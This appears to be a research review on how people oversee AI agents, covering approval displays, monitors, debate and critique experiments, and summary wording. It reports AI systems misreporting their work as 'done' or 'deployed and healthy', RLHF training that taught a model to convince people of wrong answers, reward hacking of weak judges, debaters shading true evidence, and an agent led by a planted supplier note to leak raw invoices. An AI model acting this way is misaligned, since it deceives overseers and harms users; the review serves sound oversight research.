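A code reviewer can read the finished code, but someone checking an AI agent's answer may also need to know which websites the agent visited, what it failed to find and what it assumed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran two studies of this kind of checking before the experiment with the redesigned display described earlier. Like that experiment, each study had twelve participants and used an agent that browses the web.

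In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and could follow its record of steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct figure. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and said this defeated the point, but decided to trust it.

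The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. A flowchart showed the process, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

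Participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that the agent's steps were logical, "so I would believe it is correct". But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still make a mistake in any step, such as reading the wrong price from the right page. A summary that keeps the plan but omits those details may therefore remove the evidence of the error while still giving people a reason to trust the answer. A release page could have the same effect if it describes a thorough testing process but includes little about what the tests found.

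Removing the process altogether didn't work well either. Participants using the specification took longer, consulted the full record more often, and sometimes complained that they had lost the context. The version used in the third study therefore linked the requirements and assumptions directly to the steps in the record.

The results are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. Values of about 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 count as small, medium and large. The new display reduced the time participants took to correctly identify an error (g = −0.65, 95% confidence interval −1.54 to 0.12). It barely changed accuracy (g = 0.18, interval −0.52 to 0.94). When participants missed an error, it made them more confident in their wrong judgment (g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88).

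Over all tasks, the reduction in time was smaller and even less certain (g = −0.29).

The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, an unsafe approval rate of 46%. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because participants wrongly rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one. The new display may have prevented some needless rejections, but it did not help participants catch more errors.

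The new display also made participants' confidence a worse indicator of whether the agent's answer was right. With the old display, participants who accepted the answer rated their confidence at an average of 5.0 out of 7 when it was right and 3.6 when it was wrong. With the new one, the averages were 4.7 when it was right and 4.8 when it was wrong. An approver who feels unsure can ask a colleague or look again, so a display that removes justified doubt can do harm even if she misses the same number of errors.

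### Approving an agent's next action

Hossain and colleagues asked people to stop a harmful action before it happened. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user allows the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks harmless. The request breaks the user's rule only because the agent put the raw invoices in the file several steps earlier.

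The 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, 960 in total, with 20 people using each of four displays. The first display gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original restriction and a complete chronological log. The fourth combined the same facts as the third into a statement of the action's consequences.

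| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% |
| Statement of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% |

Four principles guided the design of the last display. It quotes the user's restriction word for word, so approvers don't have to rely on memory. It takes the tool, file and recipient from the separate monitor's record. It combines the pending action and the relevant history into one statement of the result. It links that statement to the events that support it and marks any gaps in the evidence.

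In the invoice scenario, the approver sees an evidence-only display, which shows the relevant evidence but not the machine's verdict. It shows that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that the agent would send it to the auditor. It doesn't show that this breaks the rule, so the approver has to compare the consequence with the rule herself.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the short description and the full log. The benefit may be smaller for ordinary users. The first two displays did not show the restriction, but a user who had written it a few minutes earlier might remember it.

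Only the comparison between the last two displays isolates the effect of organizing the information. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimate that organizing it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. Given their model and data, there is a 95% probability that the true effect lies between a 19.7-point reduction and a 3.8-point increase (the 95% credible interval), so organizing the information may have had no effect. The researchers did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory.

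The fall in legitimate approvals, from 91.7% to 85.8%, was smaller than the fall in unsafe ones, but it would matter more if unsafe requests were rarer than in the experiment, where they made up half of the total. If only 100 of 10,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved in the same way, replacing the short description with the statement of consequences would prevent about 31 unsafe approvals and cause about 580 more refusals of legitimate requests. That could well be worthwhile if an unsafe approval leaks a company's accounts and a refusal wastes a minute. It would not be worthwhile for trivial actions, and users might turn the approvals off if they had to deal with so many needless refusals.

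The statement of consequences did not reduce unsafe approvals when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either display. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too compressed for these cases, and that a diagram of where the file came from might work better. A similar problem could arise on a release page if a failure in one component is dangerous only because of a change in another.

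### When the monitor does not know

The monitor behind the display can return three results. "Violation" means the action would break the user's rule, and "allowed" means there is enough evidence to conclude that it would not. "Unknown" means the record is too incomplete to tell. Keeping "unknown" separate prevents missing evidence from counting as a pass.

The researchers tested these results without human reviewers by having the monitor automatically block both violations and unknowns. For one agent, the number of runs with an unauthorized effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while legitimate tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100. But when the researchers removed part of the record, blocking every unknown cut the completion rate for legitimate tasks to 76.7%.

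Hossain and colleagues propose sending the unknown cases to a person, with a statement of what evidence is missing. This seems a sensible use of human attention, since the monitor can handle clear violations without help. But the volunteers never saw an "unknown" result, so the experiment does not show how people respond to one. They might investigate, or learn that most unknowns are harmless and approve them all.

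The volunteers saw only correct statements of consequences, so the experiment did not test whether they would defer to a false one. It also did not test habituation, in which people stop reading a prompt because they have approved so many like it. The volunteers made twelve decisions in about 20 minutes, half of them on malicious requests, so they had little chance to become bored or complacent.

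### Approving the plan

Some developers describe becoming habituated to approval requests. Many coding agents write a plan and ask the developer to approve it before they change any code. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) reports interviews with ten software practitioners about this step. Six described skimming plans, limiting their time on them or passing them through, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

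Some of this brief reviewing was reasonable, because developers expected to inspect the code later or could easily undo it. One developer spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. This approach fails if the later review is just as brief or if the agent's actions can't be undone. Another developer estimated that reading a skipped section would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

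The researchers then built Waypoint, a system that divides a plan into parts and lets developers challenge its assumptions, edit each part and add tests that the finished work must pass. They compared it with the ordinary planning modes of Claude Code and Codex in a study where 16 developers tried both arrangements. With Waypoint, more of the developers' changes concerned what the software should do and how to verify it, and fewer concerned how the plan was presented. The developers also spent longer reviewing and reported feeling more in control.

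These changes are more encouraging than extra time alone, because they show developers altering the substance of the plan. Developers also said they were more willing to accept the agent's intended work. Their improvements to the plan may justify this, or it may be misplaced confidence like that in the study of web agents. Planting serious errors in some of the plans would help distinguish these explanations. Repeating the test after months of daily use would show whether developers still challenged the assumptions or had gone back to pressing Enter.

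## Scalable oversight experiments in which AI helps people judge AI

A developer who reads an agent's plan carefully can usually judge whether it makes sense. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise AI work that people can't readily check unaided, often with help from another AI system. AI companies need such methods partly because they train models on human ratings. If raters can't tell a correct answer from one that is convincing but wrong, the training will reward both.

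These experiments are quite a good model of a sign-off. A person judges something with an AI's help, and the researchers already know the right answer, so they can measure how often the help leads the person to a wrong judgment. They can also vary the AI's role. It might give a verdict, argue for it, criticize someone else's answer or find relevant evidence, and the same AI can be useful in one role and harmful in another.

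### Ten groups of fact-checkers

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments at Google DeepMind on deciding whether individual sentences were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from real answers by the company's Gemini chatbot, and trained fact-checkers had already settled the correct labels by majority vote.

The researchers built an AI checker that split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected exact quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence. The researchers used the most common verdict as its answer and the share of valid attempts that agreed with that verdict as its confidence. The checker was right 87.7% of the time. Online participants working without it were right 75.1% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time.

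On the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unaided people. The researchers therefore tried confidence-based routing, which accepts the checker's verdict when its confidence is above 62% and asks people otherwise. This raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. They chose the cutoff because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

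They then tested whether the checker could help people with the 280 difficult sentences, even though it was worse at them than people were. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, took part. One group had no help. Eight saw different parts of the checker's output, which consisted of search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts and a confidence score. The last group saw two outputs with arguments for opposite verdicts.

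Only the display that showed the quotations and search results, without the checker's reasoning or verdict, clearly improved average accuracy. People who saw it were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for those without help. The table shows why it did better than the fuller displays.

| Display | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
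| Quotations and search results | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | roughly 45% |
| The same, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | roughly 45% |

(The figures of roughly 45% are estimates that follow from the other published results.)

The fullest displays helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly canceled out. The evidence-only display helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Search results alone made no clear difference in either case, perhaps because they were long and nobody had picked out the useful parts. People took longer with every kind of help than without it.

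### Why the verdicts did harm

An explanation written to support a verdict looks much the same whether the verdict is right or wrong. The quotations were real passages from websites, and they could still be useful when the checker had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Jain and colleagues suggest this but did not test it directly, since they sorted the cases by whether the final verdict was right, not by whether the evidence was sound.

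A verdict with a confidence score also reduced accuracy when the AI was wrong, even without any reasoning. Accuracy fell somewhat with a bare verdict and with reasoning but no verdict, too. Those drops were not statistically significant, but the largest was almost as large as the drop with a verdict and a confidence score, so the results don't show that a bare "pass" is harmless.

People relied too much on the checker even though the displays warned them in several places that it could be wrong. In a further test, participants could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. With the bonus, unaided people did better on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1%, compared with 61.4% without it), but those who saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts still relied on it too much. Larger payments did reduce over-reliance in the maze experiments described earlier.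 The bonus may have been too small here, because checking a fact can take several minutes of searching, whereas checking a maze takes seconds.

Adding reasoning and verdicts to the evidence-only display raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 when the AI was wrong. If those rates held elsewhere, the fuller display would give better average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time, which is true of most automated checks. But it would still be much worse at helping people catch the AI's mistakes, which is usually the reason for asking a person to sign off.

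### The 91.3% result and the effect of practice

The researchers repeated the evidence-only experiment with 264 people, so that each sentence had enough ratings for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 difficult sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the other 1,638 sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when the difficult sentences went to unaided people.

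Those final figures leave about 167 errors, about 125 of them in sentences that no person looked at because the AI was confident. Routing by confidence uses people's time efficiently, but it hides these mistakes from them. An approver who reviewed only the results an automated check marked as doubtful would have the same problem. She could also review a small random sample of the confident results, which would at least show roughly how often they were wrong.

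The improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% may be due more to practice than to the display. The unaided ratings came from the first experiment, while the people who saw the evidence could have taken part in earlier rounds. A later round tested this pool again, with an average of 471 people in each of four groups. Unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, unaided people now averaged 74.1%, close to the 75.1% that the 264 people had reached with evidence.

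In this later round, the evidence-only display no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with a confidence score reduced accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. This is probably because practiced raters could find good evidence themselves, so the checker's selection added little, while its wrong verdicts could still mislead them. Some of the apparent learning might also have come from weaker raters dropping out.

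This matters for any approval page that the same people use every day, because a display that helps new approvers could be useless or harmful a few months later, and a trial with newcomers would not reveal it. The checker was also a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old. A better checker would make fewer mistakes, but these results don't show how well people would catch the ones that remained.

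### Why a traffic light helped doctors

A confidence signal seems to have worked better in the trial by researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences, where doctors did better if they saw a traffic light and a general accuracy figure beside ChatGPT's advice. This result conflicts less with the fact-checking results than it appears to. Both groups of doctors saw the AI's advice, so the trial measured the benefit of adding the signals. When fact-checkers saw the AI's full output, adding a confidence score made almost no difference. Neither result suggests that a confidence score does harm by itself. The trial with doctors also had no evidence-only group, so it can't show whether a traffic light is better than hiding the verdict.

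One possible reason that signals helped the doctors but a confidence score did not help the fact-checkers is that the signals came from several models and the score came from one. The checker's confidence measured how often it agreed with itself, so a model that made the same mistake every time would look certain. The traffic light drew on three models from different families, which are less likely to share a mistake. But a model's agreement with itself is still somewhat informative, since the checker's confidence was fairly accurate over the full set of sentences.

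The selection of cases seems a better explanation. The main results concern the 280 sentences on which the checker was least confident, so every score was between 50% and 62%. Readers can't use a score that varies so little to decide which verdicts to doubt. The score also couldn't fall below 50%, because it was the share of attempts that agreed with the more common of two verdicts. A reader who took it literally would always have had a slight reason to follow the AI, even though people did better alone. In the trial with doctors, half of the recommendations contained planted errors. If the three models spotted even some of those errors, the light would have changed color on those recommendations.

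The tasks and the people also differed. Blinded reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning against an expert rubric, whereas the fact-checkers' ratings were either right or wrong. A doctor who sees a red light can use years of training to find out what is wrong, while an online participant with a few minutes per sentence might have no better idea than the AI. The accuracy figure may also explain some of the doctors' improvement.

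An experiment to separate these explanations should use a single task, errors the AI system makes naturally, and cases from the whole range of confidence. Every participant would see the AI's verdict. The researchers would randomly assign participants to see no additional signal, a light based on the model's agreement with itself, or a light based on other models. The two lights would have to be equally accurate overall, because otherwise one might perform better just by carrying more information.

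If selection is the explanation, both lights should help over the whole range, but the model's own light should stop helping when the analysis includes only the cases the model doubts. If the source of the signal matters more, the light from other models should do better both over the whole range and on the doubtful cases. If neither light helps fact-checkers, the next step would be to repeat the experiment with doctors. Adding a fourth group that sees only the evidence would test whether to show verdicts at all, which is the more practical question. Google DeepMind already has some of the data, because its last round showed people all 1,918 sentences with and without the confidence score.

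### Critiques and convincing mistakes

An AI can also help by pointing out flaws. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) traces this idea to experiments by Saunders and colleagues in 2022 and McAleese and colleagues in 2024. AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and in AI-written code, but the critiques sometimes described problems that did not exist. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticize. McAleese's system, CriticGPT, outperformed individual people, but Jain and colleagues note that people using it did not outperform the system alone.

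Elasky and colleagues tested critiques with much newer models, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, another instance of the same model criticized or endorsed it, and a weaker AI model judged whether it was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the judge sees arguments only from the model that proposed the answer. The critic made the judge more accurate in three of five pairs of models, mostly because the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to a single independent critique.

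In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers. The judge also checked the answer itself much less often once a critic had commented, and relied on the critic's word instead. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and all the judges were AI models. Still, people in the prescribing and code review experiments made a similar mistake when they accepted an aid's findings without checking for themselves.

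Training can make mistakes harder to spot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested the effect of this training on reading comprehension questions and programming tasks, where the researchers could check answers automatically. People judged answers the model gave before and after the training, and the researchers measured how often they approved wrong ones (an unsafe approval rate). The researchers counted only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in the rate would reflect how convincing the wrong answers were, not how many there were. They found that the training made the model better at convincing people that wrong answers were right, although nobody had asked it to deceive anyone.

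This problem extends beyond one training method. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes earlier research in which misleading AI explanations were more persuasive than accurate ones. A fluent explanation of why a release is safe could therefore be weak evidence for an approver, particularly if the model that wrote it was trained on the approval of people like her.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied a related problem by training a model on mathematics with a weaker AI model as the judge. When the judge saw only the model's answers, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's errors. Adding a critic largely prevented this and led to higher accuracy on new problems. But the researchers warn that an unconstrained critic may also learn to exploit the judge. They used no human judges, so it is unclear how well the method would protect a person.

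### Debate with human judges

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Supporters hope that it is easier to expose a lie than to defend one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews early experiments, in which short debates did not help people answer reading comprehension questions, but longer ones did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Debate may therefore help mainly by giving the judge information.

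Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with a total of 507 people. Each question paired a true statement with a false one about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft or 3D-printed organs. In the main experiment, participants chose a statement, read a debate between two instances of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028). In the consultancy experiment, where one AI argued for one statement and the participant could ask it questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Consultancy still made people more confident, so it gave them false reassurance.

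The evidence for debate is weaker than the headline percentages suggest. They correspond to 38 of 92 people who were right before the debate and 53 afterwards, and the 95% confidence interval for the final figure is about 47% to 67%. Guessing would give 50%, so people may have done little better than chance even after the debate. The debate group also started about ten points below the consultancy group. On final scores alone, the debate group was 9 points ahead, with an interval from about 6 points behind to 24 ahead. Debate probably helps more than a one-sided argument, but these results are too imprecise to establish how much more.

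*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier test, used claims about COVID-19, and its judges also had to rely on the arguments because they couldn't see the sources. According to Carro and colleagues, its human judges started from higher accuracy and gained less. The DeepMind fact-checkers, who could search the web, were 64.9% accurate when shown two opposing outputs, slightly below their 67.3% without help. That test had only a single exchange, the model wasn't trained to argue both sides, and the display had twice as much text as any other. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that debate helps people less when they can look up the evidence.

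Votes by several judges looked more promising. Carro and colleagues regrouped participants' answers and found that weighted votes, which gave confident judges more influence, rose from 45.8% correct before the debate to 65.3% after it. In groups that discussed the case after reading the debate, discussion did not improve accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after). If this holds up, a team with two approvers should collect their judgments separately before they talk. However, the voting groups existed only in the analysis, and the researchers call their results on multiple judges preliminary.

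AI models did not reliably benefit from judging the same debates. With no beliefs assigned beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. A debate format that helps a team's human approvers may therefore not help an AI model that replaces them.

### Misleading people with true statements

A page of evidence can mislead even if every item on it is true. Suppose an AI assistant has 20 test reports on a release, and each report has a 90% chance of being favorable if the release is safe and a 50% chance if it is unsafe. The approver initially thinks the release is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If the assistant picks five reports at random and all are favorable, the chance that the release is unsafe falls from 50% to about 5%. But if the assistant looks for five favorable reports, it will find them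 more than 99% of the time even when the release is unsafe. The approver sees the same page in both cases, but in the second the chance that the release is unsafe is still about 50%.

The approver therefore needs to know how the assistant chose the evidence. A line such as "5 of 20 reports shown, 9 unfavorable" would make this kind of selection obvious, as long as something other than the assistant counts the reports.

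Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) develop a mathematical version of this concern in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. They point out that many different honest arguments can win a debate, so a debater can choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and how to order them to serve some other purpose. The judge may reach the right verdict on the question and still form a skewed view of something else.

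Holland and colleagues demonstrate this possibility in a formal debate where one side reports a long series of probability estimates. The other side can challenge any estimate, and the judge then checks it by sampling. Because sampling is imprecise, the judge has to tolerate small errors, so a debater can shade every estimate slightly in a chosen direction without losing. Each shift reveals very little about the hidden subject, but the total amount revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, they have the opponent look for persistent deviations across several rounds, which limits this strategy but gives the judge more work.

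The proof concerns the information in a transcript and doesn't show that a person would notice or act on it. Experiments on people and AI agents offer some support for the broader worry. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found in a study of 120 people that manipulative framing of AI output changed their behavior and that appeals to authority had the strongest effect, but it did not separately test the framing of true statements. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) does concern truthful evidence, but its subjects are AI agents.

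The fact-checking experiments can establish only a limited amount about evidence-only displays, because DeepMind's checker had no stake in the outcome. It learned to look for evidence both for and against each claim, and software confirmed that its quotations were genuine. An AI agent that selects the evidence about its own work might well have a stake in the outcome. Hiding the agent's verdict would not help much if the agent had already removed the evidence against that verdict.

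## Trials of how findings are worded and laid out

A summary can mislead even when every figure is correct and the evidence isn't selective, because readers also respond to wording and layout. Medical researchers have tested this by randomly assigning readers different summaries of the same study.

### Spin in medical abstracts

Spin is reporting that makes a treatment look more beneficial than the results show, for example by skipping the main result and emphasizing a better secondary one. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* found spin in 57% of 93 abstracts of heart and circulation trials whose main result was not statistically significant.

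*Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, by Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014), reports what seems to be the first randomized trial of how spin affects readers. The researchers rewrote abstracts of cancer trials with nonsignificant main results to remove the spin. Of 300 clinicians, half read an original abstract and half a rewritten one. Those who read the spin rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). They also rated the trial as less rigorous and were more interested in reading the full article. Some of them probably sensed that something was wrong, even though the spin raised the average benefit rating.

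Later trials have had mixed results. *Effect of spin in the abstract of a randomised controlled trial* found a larger difference. The 128 physiotherapists in India who took part gave an average rating of 6.1 with spin and 4.3 without it, but the trial used a single abstract chosen for its high level of spin. *The impact of spin on the interpretations of abstracts* (2026) tested 190 clinicians and researchers on abstracts about depression treatments. It estimated that spin raised perceived effectiveness by 0.53 points, with an interval from −0.01 to 1.07, so the result is better described as inconclusive than as a failed replication.

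*Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians* (Shinohara and colleagues, 2017) reports the clearest null result. Among 622 primary care doctors in Japan, an overstated conclusion changed the rating of benefit by only 0.07 points (95% confidence interval −0.28 to 0.42). Shinohara's group changed only the conclusion and stated the main result clearly in the results section of both versions, whereas Boutron's group had changed every section of the abstracts, including which secondary results appeared.

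An exaggerated conclusion may therefore do little harm when the main result is stated plainly just above it. But some of the exaggerations were also rather mild, since at least two of the five overstated conclusions included the fact that the treatment had not improved the main symptoms.

### When the honest version misleads

For *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers' interpretation*, Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022) wrote different versions of an abstract for an invented trial of two back pain drugs, Naranex and Bulofil. They asked 297 people, mostly health students, to rate how much they agreed that Naranex was better, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). In every version, Naranex did better by 1.31 points on a 24-point disability scale. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 2.70 in half of the versions, just short of statistical significance,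 and from 0.08 to 2.54 in the others, which is just significant.

When the result was not significant, the median answer was 1 without spin and 6 with it. The median was 7 with or without spin when the result was significant.

The spin influenced readers, but the version without spin misled them too. An advantage of 1.31 points with an interval that barely includes zero is weak evidence that Naranex is better, and is not evidence that the drugs are equal. Readers who saw "no statistically significant difference" apparently took it to mean there was no difference. A small change in the interval, along with the wording that went with it, moved the median from one end of the scale to the other.

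An approver could make the same mistake with the sentence "the new version caused no significant increase in crashes". The sentence may be accurate, but if the test was short, the crash rate could still have doubled. Giving the interval as well is sensible but may not be enough, since all of Jankowski's readers were given it. Explaining the interval in words would probably help, for example "the test was too small to rule out twice as many crashes".

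### Tables of findings and drug facts boxes

Medical reviews often put their results in a summary-of-findings table, with one row for each outcome that matters to patients. Certainty ratings usually follow GRADE, which has four levels from high to very low. *Effects of immersive virtual reality on limb motor function* has a typical example about stroke recovery. The row for manual dexterity shows a small, statistically significant benefit across seven studies with 224 participants, but the certainty of the evidence is rated very low. Someone who read only "significant benefit" would miss both the rating and the comment explaining it, which lists small samples and a risk of bias among the reasons.

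Many of these tables also give absolute numbers, such as how many patients in 1,000 would have a stroke with and without a drug. This matters because a drug that "halves the risk" might prevent 100 strokes per 1,000 patients or only one.

There is much less evidence on whether the tables improve decisions. The systematic review *The effectiveness of interventions to disseminate the results* found five studies of formats for summarizing medical reviews, and all five aimed to improve understanding. *Comparison between the standard and a new alternative format* (Carrasco-Labra, Brignardello-Petersen and colleagues, 2015) describes a planned trial of two versions of the table. The trial can help a designer choose between them, but it can't show whether a table is better than prose.

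Drug facts boxes, a similar format for patients and prescribers, put the numbers for a drug's benefits beside those for its harms on one page. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* reproduces the box for aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The box reports that the two main trials, taken together, found no meaningful difference from placebo in memory, reasoning or daily functioning, and it gives figures for brain swelling and bleeding. According to the same review, randomized trials found that consumers with a facts box understood more and made better-informed choices than those with standard drug information.

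One of the review's authors helped invent the fact box, and other researchers are more cautious about it. *Risk communication in tables versus text* points out that an earlier experiment compared fact boxes with official leaflets that were long, hard to understand and did not contain the same information about benefits and harms, so the box's advantage could come from the extra numbers rather than the layout. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* reports that a guideline on health information found only two small trials of fact boxes, both favorable, and made no clear recommendation.

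It matters which explanation is right if a team plans to rearrange its existing summary without adding anything. It may not matter much for a new approval page, which can include both the numbers and the table. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues on approving an agent's actions, most of the improvement also came from giving people more information.

### Expressing uncertainty

Percentages can hide how much evidence there is. "50% of permission checks failed" could mean one of two or 500 of 1,000, while "5 of 10" states the total and takes no more space. Germany's Harding Center for Risk Literacy writes its fact boxes in natural frequencies, which are counts of people out of a stated total. Counts also make some calculations easier to follow, as in the earlier example, where "of 9,125 releases that passed, 100 were defective" is clearer than the prior risk, miss rate and pass rate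 behind it.

A page can also state what nobody tested. The prescribing trial with medical students offers some indirect support for doing so. A direct test would give two groups of approvers the same page, add a line such as "not tested: accounts shared by several users" for only one group, and compare how many in each group investigated.

Designers can express an AI's uncertainty in words, as a number or with colored highlights, and they have to decide how much text each signal should cover. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared signals for individual tokens (words or pieces of words), for relations between things the AI mentioned, and for the whole answer. Token-level signals made people agree with the AI more, but there was no evidence that people got better at detecting its errors. Signals for the whole answer or for relations made people less confident in their own final answers.

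Relation-level signals also led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. They seem to have treated the AI's account of its own uncertainty as a substitute for checking. This is a serious drawback for an approval page, where an unmarked sentence might seem verified.

Links to evidence have a similar weakness. They help approvers who open them but may falsely reassure those who don't. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which access to sources may have helped people identify wrong answers, and other research in which citations increased trust even when the support was weak.

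### Summaries that language models write

Readers of a spun abstract could usually have worked out the truth from the numbers it reported. But when the summary is wrong, better layout does not help, and the reader has to check the source.

When language models summarize research, they often state broader conclusions than the research does. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes: dropping a limit on whom the result applied to, turning a past result into a present-tense fact, and turning a finding into a recommendation. One abstract concluded that two doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in certain young patients. A model's summary called the drug "an effective and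 safe treatment option".

The table shows how often the newer models introduced a broad conclusion when summarizing 100 medical abstracts. Twenty of the abstracts already contained one, so the highest possible rate is 80%.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | not tested |
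| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse. The models' summaries of full articles also had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion as medical experts' summaries of the same articles.

These figures measure wording, and some of the changes are minor. Replacing "coffee did not increase" with "coffee does not increase" counts as an overgeneralization, although many readers would hardly notice. How much the wording matters depends on the reader, and *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret unqualified generalizations differently. In a release summary, the difference could be important, because changing "no unauthorized user opened a file in 300 tests" to "unauthorized users cannot open files" turns a result into a guarantee that the tests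 do not support.

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones have a related problem. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers and asked six current systems whether anyone had already studied them. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied. It said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. It usually acknowledged that the question was open but described earlier work as having covered most of it.

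The six systems claimed 43 times that a cited paper nearly answered the question, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When asked to check the papers separately, the systems rejected 31 of the 34, so they could mostly detect the error but still made it when writing prose. A model summarizing a release might make the same error by describing old tests as nearly covering a new feature.

Zyskind fixed this by not letting the model write the final answer. A fixed template stated the yes-or-no judgment first and then filled in the results of the separate paper checks, which raised Astra's rate of plain answers from 8% to 95%. Telling the models to begin with their judgment helped much less, because the prose that followed still made the questions sound partly answered. Zyskind tested only one kind of question, and the "readers" in the study were other AI models, so it is unclear how much the vague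 answers would mislead people. Still, there seems to be little reason to let a model paraphrase results that fit in a template.

### Agents' reports on their own work

A coding agent usually finishes with a report on what it changed and tested. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 such reports from real projects with records of what the agents had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence. The published figures imply that about one in five individual claims was unsound.

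In a separate set of reports that users had challenged, the false claims often appeared beside real successes. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its work to the wrong place, an error that an approver would have missed by checking only that the tests had passed. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy result came from the previous version.

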